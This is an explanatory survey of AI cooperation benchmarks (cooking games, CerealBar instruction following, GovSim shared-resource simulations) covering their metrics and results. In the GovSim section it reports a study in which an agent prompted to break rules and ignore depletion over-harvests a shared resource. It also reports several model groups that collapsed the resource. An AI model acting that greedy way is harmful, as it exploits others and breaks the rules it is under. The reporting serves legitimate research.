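A 2026 extension of the benchmark, *Beyond Task Success*, addresses this last problem by adding kitchens in which either cook could finish the dish alone, so that working together becomes a way to save time. Researchers can then see whether a team cooperates when cooperation is worthwhile, and whether the cooperation helps. Two cooks who spend their time making requests and correcting misunderstandings could easily be slower than one cook working alone.

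The study checks each game's record for redundant actions, how promptly the partner responded to requests, and whether the messages were useful. It also pairs models from three families and varies which model plays Bob and which plays Alice. In the original tests the same model played both, so they couldn't show how much a team depends on that assignment.

Even when teams completed the task, they often took unnecessary actions, responded late to requests or ignored them, and relied on the game's checker to correct their mistakes. The results also depended strongly on which model played which role, so a good score for one pairing is weak evidence of how well either model would do with another partner. Prompts that encouraged theory of mind, meaning reasoning about what the partner knows and intends, improved some measures but did not reliably eliminate the failures.

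## Cooking games in which one model directs every cook

Under full joint control, one model decides what every cook does, so the task becomes one of scheduling. The model has to work out which jobs come first, who does them, and how to keep two cooks from waiting for the same chopping board. If a soup needs an onion and a plate, it sends one cook for each. It doesn't have to predict a partner's next move, interpret a message or guess a convention. This rules out two problems that can occur in Collab-Overcooked, where a dish can fail because one cook asks for the wrong thing or the other ignores the request.

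Separate policies each use only one cook's history (h₁ or h₂), while a joint policy chooses both actions using both histories:

separate control: π₁(a₁ | h₁) and π₂(a₂ | h₂)

joint control: π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂)

A joint policy can reproduce any pair of separate policies, so the best joint policy scores at least as well as the best pair. Finding good separate policies can also be very hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) attributes the difficulty to agents that cannot see the full state.

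Separate agents can also clash when they see everything, as in the grid game with four agents. In one experiment from *Theory of Scene*, two copies of a language model had to pick different balls without talking. With no randomness in their answers, they kept choosing the same ball and never finished the task. A single model in charge of both could have given each a different ball.

Joint control gets harder with more cooks because the number of combined actions grows quickly. If each cook has ten options, two cooks have 100 combinations and four have 10,000. A model that directs several players also takes longer to respond. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of control in a shooting game with four teammates. Joint control improved the team's score when the game waited for the model. The benefit shrank when the game kept running while the model responded, and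 it almost vanished at the fastest setting. None of the three cooking games below penalises slow responses, which favours joint control.

### CuisineWorld and the Collaboration Score

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen with 33 dishes in which a language model directs up to four cooks. At each step, the model gives every cook a command, such as getting an ingredient or turning on a blender. Every cook can reach every location, so they don't block each other's way, but they do compete for equipment. New orders arrive at a fixed interval and expire if not completed in time.

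The Collaboration Score is the share of orders the team completes, averaged over several intervals:

CoS = (1/M) Σ completedᵢ / (completedᵢ + failedᵢ)

M is the number of intervals tested, normally five. For example, GPT-4 directed two cooks on one of the intermediate levels. From the shortest interval to the longest, the cooks completed 10 of 26 orders, 10 of 17, 11 of 13, 12 of 12 and 11 of 11. The score is

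(0.385 + 0.588 + 0.846 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.764

A single cook can complete many of the orders, so the collaboration score doesn't directly measure collaboration. A better test is whether extra cooks raise the score. GPT-4 averaged 0.673 over the 12 levels with two cooks, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four. The third cook brought only a small gain and the fourth none, although Gong and colleagues conclude that more cooks generally make the team more efficient. When orders came most slowly, the completion rate fell from 94% with two cooks to 86% with four.

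The score also depends heavily on how well the model recovers from invalid commands. Without the game's feedback, such as the message that a command was impossible, GPT-4 repeated its mistakes and got stuck, and its score in the example fell from 0.764 to 0.311.

In one study, 12 people played alone or with one to three cooks directed by the model. They completed a larger share of the orders with help, but adding a second or third helper made no significant difference. Players often felt sidelined when there were more helpers. This version again includes a partner the model doesn't control, but the gain over playing alone could come simply from having more cooks.

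*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared joint control with two alternatives in the same kitchen. In one, a separate copy of a model controlled each cook. In the other, a stronger model wrote a general plan whenever an order arrived, was completed or expired, and a weaker model chose each cook's actions. The table shows completed orders, with the cost of the model calls in the last column.

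| Who decides | 1 cook | 3 cooks | 6 cooks | Cost with 6 cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet directs all cooks | 26 | 66 | 98 | $27.10 |
| GPT-4o directs all cooks | 20 | 33 | 40 | $15.80 |
| One copy of Llama 3.1-70B per cook | 14 | 22 | 40 | $26.00 |
| Claude plans, one copy of Llama per cook | 21 | 57 | 77 | $15.90 |

Teams directed by Claude completed the most orders, but Claude is also a stronger model than Llama and was already well ahead with one cook, when there was nobody to coordinate. The growth from one cook to six is more informative. Output nearly quadrupled under Claude, nearly tripled with separate copies of Llama and only doubled under GPT-4o, so joint control doesn't guarantee that a team makes good use of extra cooks. Giving the Llama cooks a plan from Claude almost doubled their output with six cooks, and it cost less than either having Claude direct everyone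 or running Llama without a plan.

### ParaCook and parallel work

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly a team finishes its orders as well as whether it finishes them. It represents the work as a directed acyclic graph, in which each step is a point and an arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. An arrow can also include a delay, such as the time meat has to spend in the pan. Steps with no path of arrows between them can run in parallel if there is enough equipment.

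To make a burger with lettuce, a cook chops the meat (4 time units), fries it (24), chops the lettuce (4) and puts everything on a plate with bread. Suppose the team has to make two of these burgers, with two chopping boards and two pans. Ignoring walking, the plans compare as follows:

- One cook who finishes each step before starting the next needs 64 units.
- One cook who chops while the meat fries needs 32 units. The second pan starts at 8 and finishes at 32.
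- Two cooks who each make one burger need 28 units, the time it takes to chop and fry one piece of meat.

A single cook can achieve most of the saving by using the waiting time, and a second cook saves only 4 more units. A fast finish therefore shows that the model scheduled the work well, but not necessarily that it coordinated the cooks well.

In most of the tests, a language model wrote a complete plan for one to three cooks before any of them moved. The cooks could walk through each other. GPT-5 did best, with valid plans for 65% of the tasks overall and 45% of the hard ones. People completed every task in the subset they played. Successful plans took much less time to carry out with two cooks than with one. A third cook helped little, probably because each kitchen had only two stations of each type.

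Zhang and colleagues also measure agent utilisation, the average share of time the cooks spend working. On the hard tasks, cooks directed by GPT-5 were busy for more of the time than cooks directed by people, yet they finished later. GPT-5's successful plans took 88 time units on average when it reasoned step by step, compared with 74 for people, and nearly all the extra time was spent walking. Utilisation appears to count walking as work, so needless trips can raise it.

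The researchers then removed the kitchen and gave the models only the graph, the durations and the number of workers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 always produced valid schedules, which took 1% to 7% longer than the best possible ones. The models could therefore divide and order the work well, but they had more trouble turning a schedule into legal moves in a kitchen. For example, some plans sent a cook to a square that a workstation occupied.

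### DuoCook's kitchens

ParaCook gives the model the kitchen map as text. In DuoCook, Jiao and colleagues show a top-down picture of the kitchen, with labelled grid squares, to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The picture shows where the ingredients and equipment are, what is in the pots and where the other cook stands. The accompanying text gives the recipes, the orders and the other cook's current operation, but not the location of any station, so the model has to find its target squares in the picture.

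DuoCook's joint control is looser than ParaCook's. The game queries the model separately for each cook, whenever that cook finishes an operation, fails or gets stuck, and no single call plans for both. The model keeps no memory between calls, but each prompt includes that cook's last six decisions. The prompt also includes what the other cook is doing and which stations it has claimed, but not what it will do next, so the model still has to anticipate its partner to some extent, even though the same model controls both cooks.

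Coding agents built the 20 kitchens in Unreal Engine from layouts in the original video game, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The kitchens fall into five categories.

| Category | Maps | What the cooks face |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | Each cook can complete orders alone |
| Shared equipment | 4 | The cooks have to share stations such as chopping boards or pots |
| Dynamic | 4 | Counters or parts of the floor move every 500 steps |
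| Dynamic with shared equipment | 4 | The kitchen moves and the cooks share equipment |
| Separated workspaces | 3 | Neither cook can cross, so they pass ingredients or plates over a counter |

Each game lasts 4,000 steps. An order for a salad or soup arrives at the start and every 1,000 steps after that, making four in total, and each expires after 3,000 steps. A correct delivery earns

R = 20 + m × b(w)

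where w is how long the order has waited, b is the tip and m is a multiplier for consecutive deliveries. The tip is 8 points for a wait of up to 1,350 steps, 5 up to 2,100, 3 up to 2,550 and nothing after that. The multiplier is 1 for the first two deliveries in a streak, then 2, 3 and 4. An expired order ends the streak.

Suppose the team delivers the first three orders after waits of 1,200, 1,800 and 1,300 steps. The scores are

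1. 20 + 1 × 8 = 28
2. 20 + 1 × 5 = 25
3. 20 + 2 × 8 = 36

The total is 89 points. Four quick deliveries would earn 28 + 28 + 36 + 44 = 136, the highest possible score.

### Results on the 20 maps

Jiao and colleagues tested five models and a script with access to the location of every station and the set of possible operations. The script follows a fixed list of priorities, such as delivering a finished dish before starting another. In the table, "valid commands" is the share of a model's commands with a possible operation and a target on or next to the right station.

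| Controller | Average score | Orders completed | Maps with a delivery | Valid commands | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1 | 35.0% | 18 | 85% | $5.41 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.6 | 28.8% | 16 | 76% | $1.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.8 | 12.5% | 8 | 55% | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.2 | 8.8% | 5 | 71% | $4.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8 | 7.5% | 6 | 50% | $0.33 |
| Script | 20.2 | 21.3% | 14 | not applicable | none |

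No team completed all four orders in any game, and almost half of the models' games ended without a correct delivery, so long streaks were rare. GPT-6 Astra earned about 25 points per delivery, so in practice the score mostly reflects the number of dishes delivered.

Each model played each map once under these conditions, so the ranking only describes these games. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 is five orders out of 80 and might not hold in a second round. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the scores may understate what they can do.

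GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 beat the script even though they had to find the stations in a picture. This suggests that they chose and sequenced jobs better than the script, which used fixed priorities. But the script is a weak baseline for scheduling, because it served seven dishes that nobody had ordered and its designers did not adjust it to each map.

The difference was largest on the three maps with separated workspaces, where GPT-6 Astra completed seven of the 12 orders (58%) and the script completed one (8%). Passing items across a counter is the script's lowest priority, which probably explains much of its failure. GPT-6 Astra did better on these maps than on the other 17, where it completed 31% of the orders. When one model controls both cooks, it may be able to plan a handover like any other step in the recipe.

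### Separating perception from planning

Between 15% and 50% of the models' commands were invalid. The measure counts these all as the same kind of error, and the cause is often unclear. If a model tells a cook to serve soup from a pot that isn't ready, it may have misread the picture or lost track of the recipe. If it sends a cook to the wrong square to chop an onion, it may have confused two grid labels or misunderstood which station it needed.

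Giving valid commands is also not enough for a good score. Claude Opus 5 gave a larger share of valid commands than Qwen3.8-27B (71% against 55%) but completed fewer orders (seven against ten). It may have chosen jobs that were possible but unhelpful, though the published measures can't confirm this. Listing the station locations in the text would help separate perception errors from planning errors, but no test condition did this.

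The researchers tested whether a shared notebook helps. With each decision, a cook could record up to three observations, such as the contents of a square, for both cooks to read later. The main results above come from runs with the notebook. The table shows how many of the 80 orders each model completed with and without it.

| Model | Without notebook | With notebook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 28 |
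| Muse Spark 1.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 7 |

The totals are almost the same, 72 and 74. The clearest result was for Claude Opus 5, which scored higher with the notebook on four maps, lower on none and the same on 16. A sign test ignores the ties, so four improvements out of four give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The test therefore had little power to detect a benefit. There may also have been little to gain, because every picture already shows the whole kitchen. A notebook for plans might be more useful than one for observations.

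In the other test, the researchers shortened the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440 and left out the notebook. The short version kept the recipes and basic rules but dropped the station descriptions, the strategic advice and the information about the other cook. GPT-6 Astra completed 21 orders, down from 31, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 3, down from 10. Both also gave more invalid commands. Neither drop was statistically significant. The researchers also made all these cuts at once, so the test can't show which one mattered.

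The other three models scored about the same with either prompt. Muse Spark 1.3 completed 19 orders both times, although the short prompt left out what the other cook was doing and which stations that cook had claimed. The picture still showed the other cook, so the model may have inferred what it needed from that, or it may have made little use of the omitted information in the first place.

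## CerealBar, where a leader gives written instructions to a follower

In CerealBar, the leader plans for both players, as the model does in DuoCook, but a separate follower has to carry out half of the plan. The leader can direct the follower only through written instructions. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan et al., 2019) introduced the game to study people who instruct a program and also act alongside it. They can make up for a weak follower by writing simpler instructions or doing some of the work themselves. For example, they might keep a short job that is hard to describe and hand over a long one that is easy to describe.

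### The rules

The players walk around a 3D landscape with houses, trees and ponds, where cards lie on the ground. Each card shows one, two or three copies of a coloured shape. Stepping on a card selects it, and stepping on it again deselects it. The pair earns a point when the selected cards form a valid set, which is exactly three cards with different colours, different shapes and different counts. Those cards then disappear and three new ones appear.

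| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| View | The whole map | Only what is ahead |
| Steps per turn | 5 | 10 |
| Time per turn | 45 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Language | Writes instructions | Reads them but cannot reply |

Writing an instruction uses no steps, and the leader can queue several. The follower has to mark the current instruction as finished before seeing the next one. If the queue is empty when the leader's turn ends, the follower misses a turn.

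Each player starts with six turns. Completing a set adds turns, but this bonus shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The game ends if a pair makes no set in its first six turns, and a good pair can reach 65. Early mistakes therefore lose a pair both points and the turns to earn more, so a follower that helps to score half as many points is not necessarily half as good.

### Making one set

In an example game from Suhr and colleagues, the leader wants cards showing a red square, some yellow hearts and three green stars. Each card must have a different count, so the yellow card has to show two hearts. The red square is close to the leader. One of the other cards is close to the follower, and the third is much further away. The leader takes the square and leaves the other two cards to the follower, who has twice as many steps.

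The leader first tells the follower to turn left and head towards the hearts without picking them up yet, which gets the follower into position early. The leader then tells the follower to pick up the hearts, run past the leader towards a bush that sticks out, and look for the stars on the opposite side. The leader can see the stars on the map, but the follower may not see them until it has passed the bush, so the leader describes the route using landmarks.

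If the follower runs out of steps on the way, it continues on its next turn. Once it reaches the stars and the leader has the square, the pair scores. The follower then marks the instruction as finished. If the leader has already queued an instruction for the next set, the follower can use any remaining steps to start on it.

If the leader's instruction mentions a bush and there are two, the follower can't ask which one the leader means. It has to guess, and the leader learns which bush it chose only by watching where it goes. In Collab-Overcooked, a cook who receives an unclear request can reply to it, and in MineCollab the agents talk as equals.

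The leader does most of the coordinating in CerealBar, although *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) describes it as a test that emphasises coordination between agents. The leader chooses the set, divides the work and decides what needs explaining. A follower that makes its own plans is likely to interfere with the leader's. Testing a program as the follower therefore mainly tests whether it understands instructions about places and objects.

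### Why mistakes accumulate

Suhr and colleagues recorded 1,526 games between people and kept 1,202 of them, which contain 23,979 instructions. Researchers can use the recordings to test a trained follower without a live leader. The program takes the follower's place while the leader's original moves and instructions play back.

The leader wrote each instruction for a person who had carried out the previous one. If the program stops a few steps too early or faces the wrong way, "turn left" leads somewhere else, and the next instruction starts from an even worse position. When the researchers' best model played whole recorded games, its earlier mistakes made 82% of the instructions impossible to follow. Starting every instruction from the correct position avoids this, but it doesn't test whether the program can recover from a mistake.

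The researchers' solution, cascaded evaluation, starts the program at each instruction in turn and lets it continue to the end of the game. A game with three instructions gives three tests: instructions 1 to 3, instructions 2 and 3, and instruction 3 alone. For a game with N instructions, the score is

C = (1/N) Σ Fⱼ / (N − j + 1)

where Fⱼ is the number of instructions the program follows correctly when it starts at instruction j, and N − j + 1 is the number that remain.

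Suppose programs A and B can both follow the third of three instructions from the correct position but fail the first two. Both fail all three when they start at the beginning. Starting from the second instruction, B fails it but recovers and follows the third, while A fails both. A scores (0/3 + 0/2 + 1/1) / 3 ≈ 0.33, and B scores (0/3 + 1/2 + 1/1) / 3 = 0.50. Testing only single instructions or only whole games would give them equal scores. The researchers calculate the share of the remaining points the same way.

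The last instruction counts in every test but the first counts in only one, so the measure favours programs that do well late in the game. The recorded leader also can't react to what the program does.

### The trained follower

The follower model works in two stages. First, a neural network reads the instruction and the map and predicts four things about each position: whether the follower should pass through it, whether it holds a card to select or deselect, whether it holds a card to leave alone, and whether an obstacle blocks it. A second network then uses these predictions to choose the follower's moves one at a time.

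The researchers also trained the model to recover from some of its own mistakes. They let it carry out recorded instructions and looked for cases where it selected the right cards but ended in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. For each case, they created a training example in which the next instruction starts from that wrong position. The correct answer is the shortest route to the first card the instruction requires, followed by the rest of the human follower's moves. These examples don't teach the model what to do after selecting a wrong card.

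Without these examples, the model's share of points in cascaded evaluation fell from 18.1% to 16.5% on the development games. But on single instructions, it selected the right cards slightly more often without them (59.4% against 58.2%). The differences are small, but a researcher who looked only at single instructions might have dropped the recovery training.

### Playing with human leaders

In the live test, human leaders played 109 games with the trained follower and 105 with human followers. The leaders knew that their partner could be a person or a program, but not which. The table compares these games with the recorded test games. For the human follower in the recorded games, the researchers replayed the original moves.

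| Average points | Trained follower | Human follower | Trained follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded games, from the start | 0.62 | 6.66 | 9% |
| Live games | 6.2 | 12.7 | 49% |

The same model did far better with a leader who could react. A live leader can give a new instruction after a mistake or fetch the card without the follower, so part of the 6.2 points comes from the leader's skill in working around the program's mistakes. Leaders wrote shorter instructions for the program than for human followers, averaging 8.5 words instead of 12.3, and used a vocabulary of 578 words instead of 1,037. They said they could easily tell the two kinds of partner apart and found the program frustrating. It got stuck behind objects, picked up cards nobody had mentioned and sometimes ignored instructions.

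The trained follower also had the advantage of a full map, while human followers saw only what was ahead of them. At least one leader noticed this and named the cards without explaining how to reach them. The trained follower would probably have scored lower with the same limited view as a person.

### How leaders' language changes with experience

Leaders simplified their language for the program, but made it more complex as human followers became more skilled. In *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) divided 795 of the recorded games into ten groups by date. Between the first group and the last, the average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3 and the average instruction grew from 11.9 to 14.1 words.

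This contrasts with reference games, in which one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out from several. Players of those games usually shorten their descriptions as they develop shared names for the items. A CerealBar leader can instead ask for several cards in one instruction. Experienced leaders did this more often, and the number of instructions per card selected or deselected fell from 0.88 to 0.78. CerealBar players developed few special names, probably because everyone already knows what to call a house or a green star.

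The researchers left out later games with inexperienced players, so some of the rise in scores may be due to which players remained in the data. The study also follows a changing group of players rather than fixed pairs, so it can't show how two particular people adapt to each other.

### Followers and leaders that learn from their partners

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) stopped giving the follower the full map and let it learn from its human leaders. While the follower moved, the leader could press one button to approve and another to disapprove. The researchers assigned each press to the action the leader saw 0.2 seconds earlier. An action without feedback usually took the rating of the next action that received some. The researchers retrained the follower after each round of games.

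Over 11 rounds and 3,368 games, the share of instructions the program followed correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Some of this improvement could have come from leaders learning to work with the program, so Suhr and Artzi retested the first version alongside the last one at the end. The first version now followed 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last version 83.6%, so leaders' adaptation explains only about a fifth of the gain.

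Leaders did not give the better follower longer instructions, although experienced leaders did so with human followers. Instructions still averaged about 8.6 words, and the share that mentioned several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. The 82% accuracy therefore mostly reflects requests to fetch a single card, and is weaker evidence of how well the follower handles instructions like the example with the hearts and stars.

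*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) reversed the roles, with a program leading and people following. A fixed planning algorithm chose the cards and both players' routes, and a language model based on GPT-2 learned to describe the follower's route.

The model learned from how people followed and rated its instructions. After each instruction, the person answered whether they had been able to follow it correctly and whether it was well written. If either answer was no, the instruction became an example of how not to describe the planned route. If both were yes, it became an example of how to describe the route the person had actually taken, even if that differed from the plan. For example, if the plan was to fetch a yellow star but the instruction mentioned yellow triangles and the person fetched those,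 the model could still learn from it as a correct instruction for fetching triangles.

After 14 rounds, people completed the planned task 79.3% of the time, up from 44.7%, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 10.4. Almost none of the gain came from the human partners' experience, because the first version of the model did no better when the researchers brought it back in the final round. People still completed only 33% of the plans that required the follower to fetch three cards. The scores aren't comparable with those from the original game, because in this version every card on the map disappears after a set.

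The program's instructions also became shorter and its vocabulary shrank. This was partly an improvement, because the program made fewer false statements about the map, but it also left out landmarks that people needed. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may have made up for this by searching for the card. If they found it, the vague instruction counted as a success in training. The completion rate can therefore hide extra work by the follower, just as a trained follower's live scores hide extra work by the leader.

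### CB2 and language models

*CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023) rebuilt the game to make it easier for other researchers to use. The leader can now cancel the current instruction and all queued ones during the follower's turn, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. Researchers can also add fog to shorten the follower's view, or hide the patterns on unselected cards from the follower. With the patterns hidden, the follower can't act on "get the green stars" unless the leader also explains where that card is.

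One player can sometimes make a set or two alone if the cards are close together, but Sharf and colleagues think a higher score is extremely unlikely without instructions. They trained a follower that couldn't see the full map to imitate people in 185 games. It averaged 3.15 points with human leaders, while pairs of people averaged 6.69. The ratio is close to the one from 2019, but the maps, rules and training data all changed, so the similarity doesn't show that losing the full map made no difference.

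The games also provide a simple process metric, which is how often a player steps on a card to deselect it. Deselections made up 16.5% of followers' card moves when the follower was a program and 8.7% when it was a person. For leaders, the figures were 12.7% and 8.8%. Not every deselection corrects a mistake, but the difference suggests that both players spent more of their effort correcting mistakes when the follower was a program.

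These followers were small neural networks trained on the game, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would follow or lead. *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 in a similar role, but in a different game where both players could write messages. The agent asked the person for instructions, and the model converted them into an object, a landmark and a spatial relation, such as "above the fridge". With ten participants, the agent scored considerably lower than pairs of people who also let one player lead. The model is now several generations old, and the agent never proposed a plan.

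Language models can also learn from a partner's reactions. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) presents a method that needs no feedback buttons. When a model misunderstands an instruction, the user often rephrases it, sounds frustrated or moves on to something else. The model can recognise these signs in past conversations, even when it failed the task itself, and learn from them.

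## GovSim, where agents share a resource they can exhaust

Each agent in GovSim earns its own reward from a common stock, such as the fish in a lake, and can earn more now by leaving less for everyone later. Players in CerealBar and the cooking games share a score instead. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) bases the simulation on the tragedy of the commons, the idea that people who share a pasture or fishery tend to ruin it because each gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm.

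The five agents all have the same job. They don't pass each other anything or get in each other's way, and the game pauses while they decide, so it involves almost none of the timing and division of labour that matter in a kitchen. To do well, the agents have to work out how much the group can take without exhausting the resource, agree on a limit, and hold back.

### A month in the fishery

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, and if they ask for more than there is, the program divides the fish at random. A moderator then announces every catch, and the agents discuss what to do next. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise the game ends after 12 months, but the agents don't know this. Their prompt tells them to optimise their income over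 many months.

If h(t) is the stock in month t, next month's stock is

h(t + 1) = min{100, 2 × [h(t) − total catch]}

The sustainability threshold f(t) is the most the group can take this month without shrinking next month's stock. Because the fish double each month, the threshold is half the current stock. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

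Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group can take only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each. If everyone had kept to the limit, each would have caught 20. The greedy agent gains 6 tons while the group as a whole loses 10, which makes this a social dilemma. Taking extra benefits the greedy agent only if the others cut back so the lake can refill, because it would lose far more in a collapse than it gained.

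### The scores

Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Gain is an agent's total catch. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with what it would get by taking 50 tons every month:

efficiency = total catch / (12 × 50), up to a maximum of 100%

The table shows what happens if all five agents follow the same plan.

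| Each agent's plan | Months survived | Gain per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 tons a month | 12 | 120 | 100% |
| Take 8 tons a month | 12 | 96 | 80% |
| Take 12 tons a month | 3 | 32 | 26.7% |
| Take as much as possible | 1 | 20 | 16.7% |

At 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40 to zero. At 8 tons each, the lake always refills, but the group wastes some of the stock's growth.

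Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For n agents with gains R₁ to Rₙ, it is

equality = 1 − ΣΣ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n ΣRᵢ)

where the double sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. In the example with the greedy agent, equality is 1 − 80/900, or about 91%, so a score above 90% can hide a clear case of one agent taking more than its share.

Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with f(t), the limit for the whole group. That limit is half the stock, so only one of the five agents could exceed it each month, and over-usage could never be more than 20%. But the published figures reach 71%. Those figures are probably based on each agent's equal share of the limit, which is 10 tons on a full lake.

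### The position in 2024

Piatti and colleagues also posed the same problem, with identical mathematics, in two other scenarios. In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on shared grass, and in the pollution scenario, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a shared river. The results cover 16 models (15 according to the paper's text). Each model played all five agents, with five runs per scenario. The table shows the survival rates of the five models that lasted 12 months in at least one run.

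| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Of the other 11 models, seven exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, and the remaining four did so in at least two thirds of their runs. The agents make their first catch before they talk, so these first-month failures don't measure how well the models negotiate.

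GPT-4-turbo preserved the fish in every run but the grass in none, so a score also depends on how well a model recognises the same problem in a different scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one quantity to track, while the other scenarios have two, such as sheep and grass.

A group can also survive while managing the resource poorly. In the fishery, GPT-4o groups always survived but reached only 59% efficiency, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo, because they left many fish uncaught. In one run, for example, after the group had caught 49 tons, one agent warned that they were cutting it close and another proposed a limit of 40 tons in total, even though the remaining 51 tons were already enough to refill the lake.

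### A greedy newcomer and a silent group

To test whether cooperation would survive a selfish member, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then added a fifth. Its prompt told it to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left. Across the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and equality from 94% to 72%. Every fishery group survived all 12 months. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. Every group in the pasture and pollution scenarios collapsed, usually within a month or two of the newcomer's arrival.

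In another test, the researchers removed the discussions for four of the better models. Over-usage rose by 22 percentage points, and they conclude that communication is critical for cooperation. The evidence is mixed. Groups that couldn't talk survived about one month less on average, which was not significant (p = .109), and in the fishery GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo still survived every run. If over-usage compares each catch with an equal share, it also counts harmless differences. When one agent takes 12 tons and another takes 8, the larger catch counts as over-usage, but the lake is no worse off than if each had taken 10. Talking did seem to help GPT-4o in the pollution scenario, where its groups survived 9.2 months with discussions and 2.4 without.

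*Theory of Scene* also tested GovSim without communication. Agents prompted to predict the others' actions and respond to them had a total gain of 207, while agents prompted to work out a fair division from the rules and their own role had a total gain of 400. In the ball-picking task described earlier, two copies of a model failed because they kept making the same choice. But in a fishery, five copies succeed if they all choose 10 tons, so similar agents may have an advantage over strangers.

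### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models' inability to think through the long-term effects of their actions. They gave each model four sets of questions and compared its accuracy with its survival time in the game. Survival time correlated most closely with accuracy (R² = 0.92) on the set where they asked a single agent how much it would catch. This is unsurprising, since the question is almost the same as the first decision in the game. In another set, they asked for the largest catch per agent that would keep the stock from shrinking, without mentioning that everyone would catch the same amount. They interpret success on this set (R² = 0.82) as an ability to form beliefs about others, but a model can also pass by assuming equal catches and dividing by five.

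Llama-3-70B could calculate the sustainable catch but didn't use that calculation unless prompted. It always got the answer right when the question stated that everyone would catch the same amount. When asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and in the game it emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

As a remedy, the researchers gave each agent's memory an extra sentence based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. With a full lake, for example, agents would read that the fish population will shrink next month if everyone catches more than 10 tons. Among the models that had room to improve, average survival time rose by four months and efficiency by 24 percentage points. Llama-3-70B survived every run in the fishery and pollution scenarios, but its pasture runs still collapsed in the first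 month.

This sentence contains the answer as well as the moral idea, since an agent can read off the number. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that universalization prompts helped mainly because of the number, and that prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer models coped better with implied ones. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning made the agents cooperate.

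### Replications and mixed groups

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models and three runs per model. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake with 99.5% efficiency, while GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied it immediately. With the universalization sentence added, GPT-4o-mini reached 100% efficiency.

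The GPT-4o-mini agents each caught 20 tons and had an over-usage score of 100%, which is consistent with a limit of 10 tons per agent. In the original study, however, a group whose agents also caught 20 tons each scored about 60%, so the two studies' over-usage figures aren't comparable.

Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, could also sustain the resource. This challenges the original conclusion that only the largest models can.

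Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed story with the same mathematics, in which housemates have to remove trash before it makes their home unlivable. Eight of 11 models passed every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. The researchers suggest loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, as an explanation. They also saw agents discuss taking turns, as people do with chores, which agents never did in the fishery. A model's score in one story is therefore weak evidence of its ability to cooperate in general.

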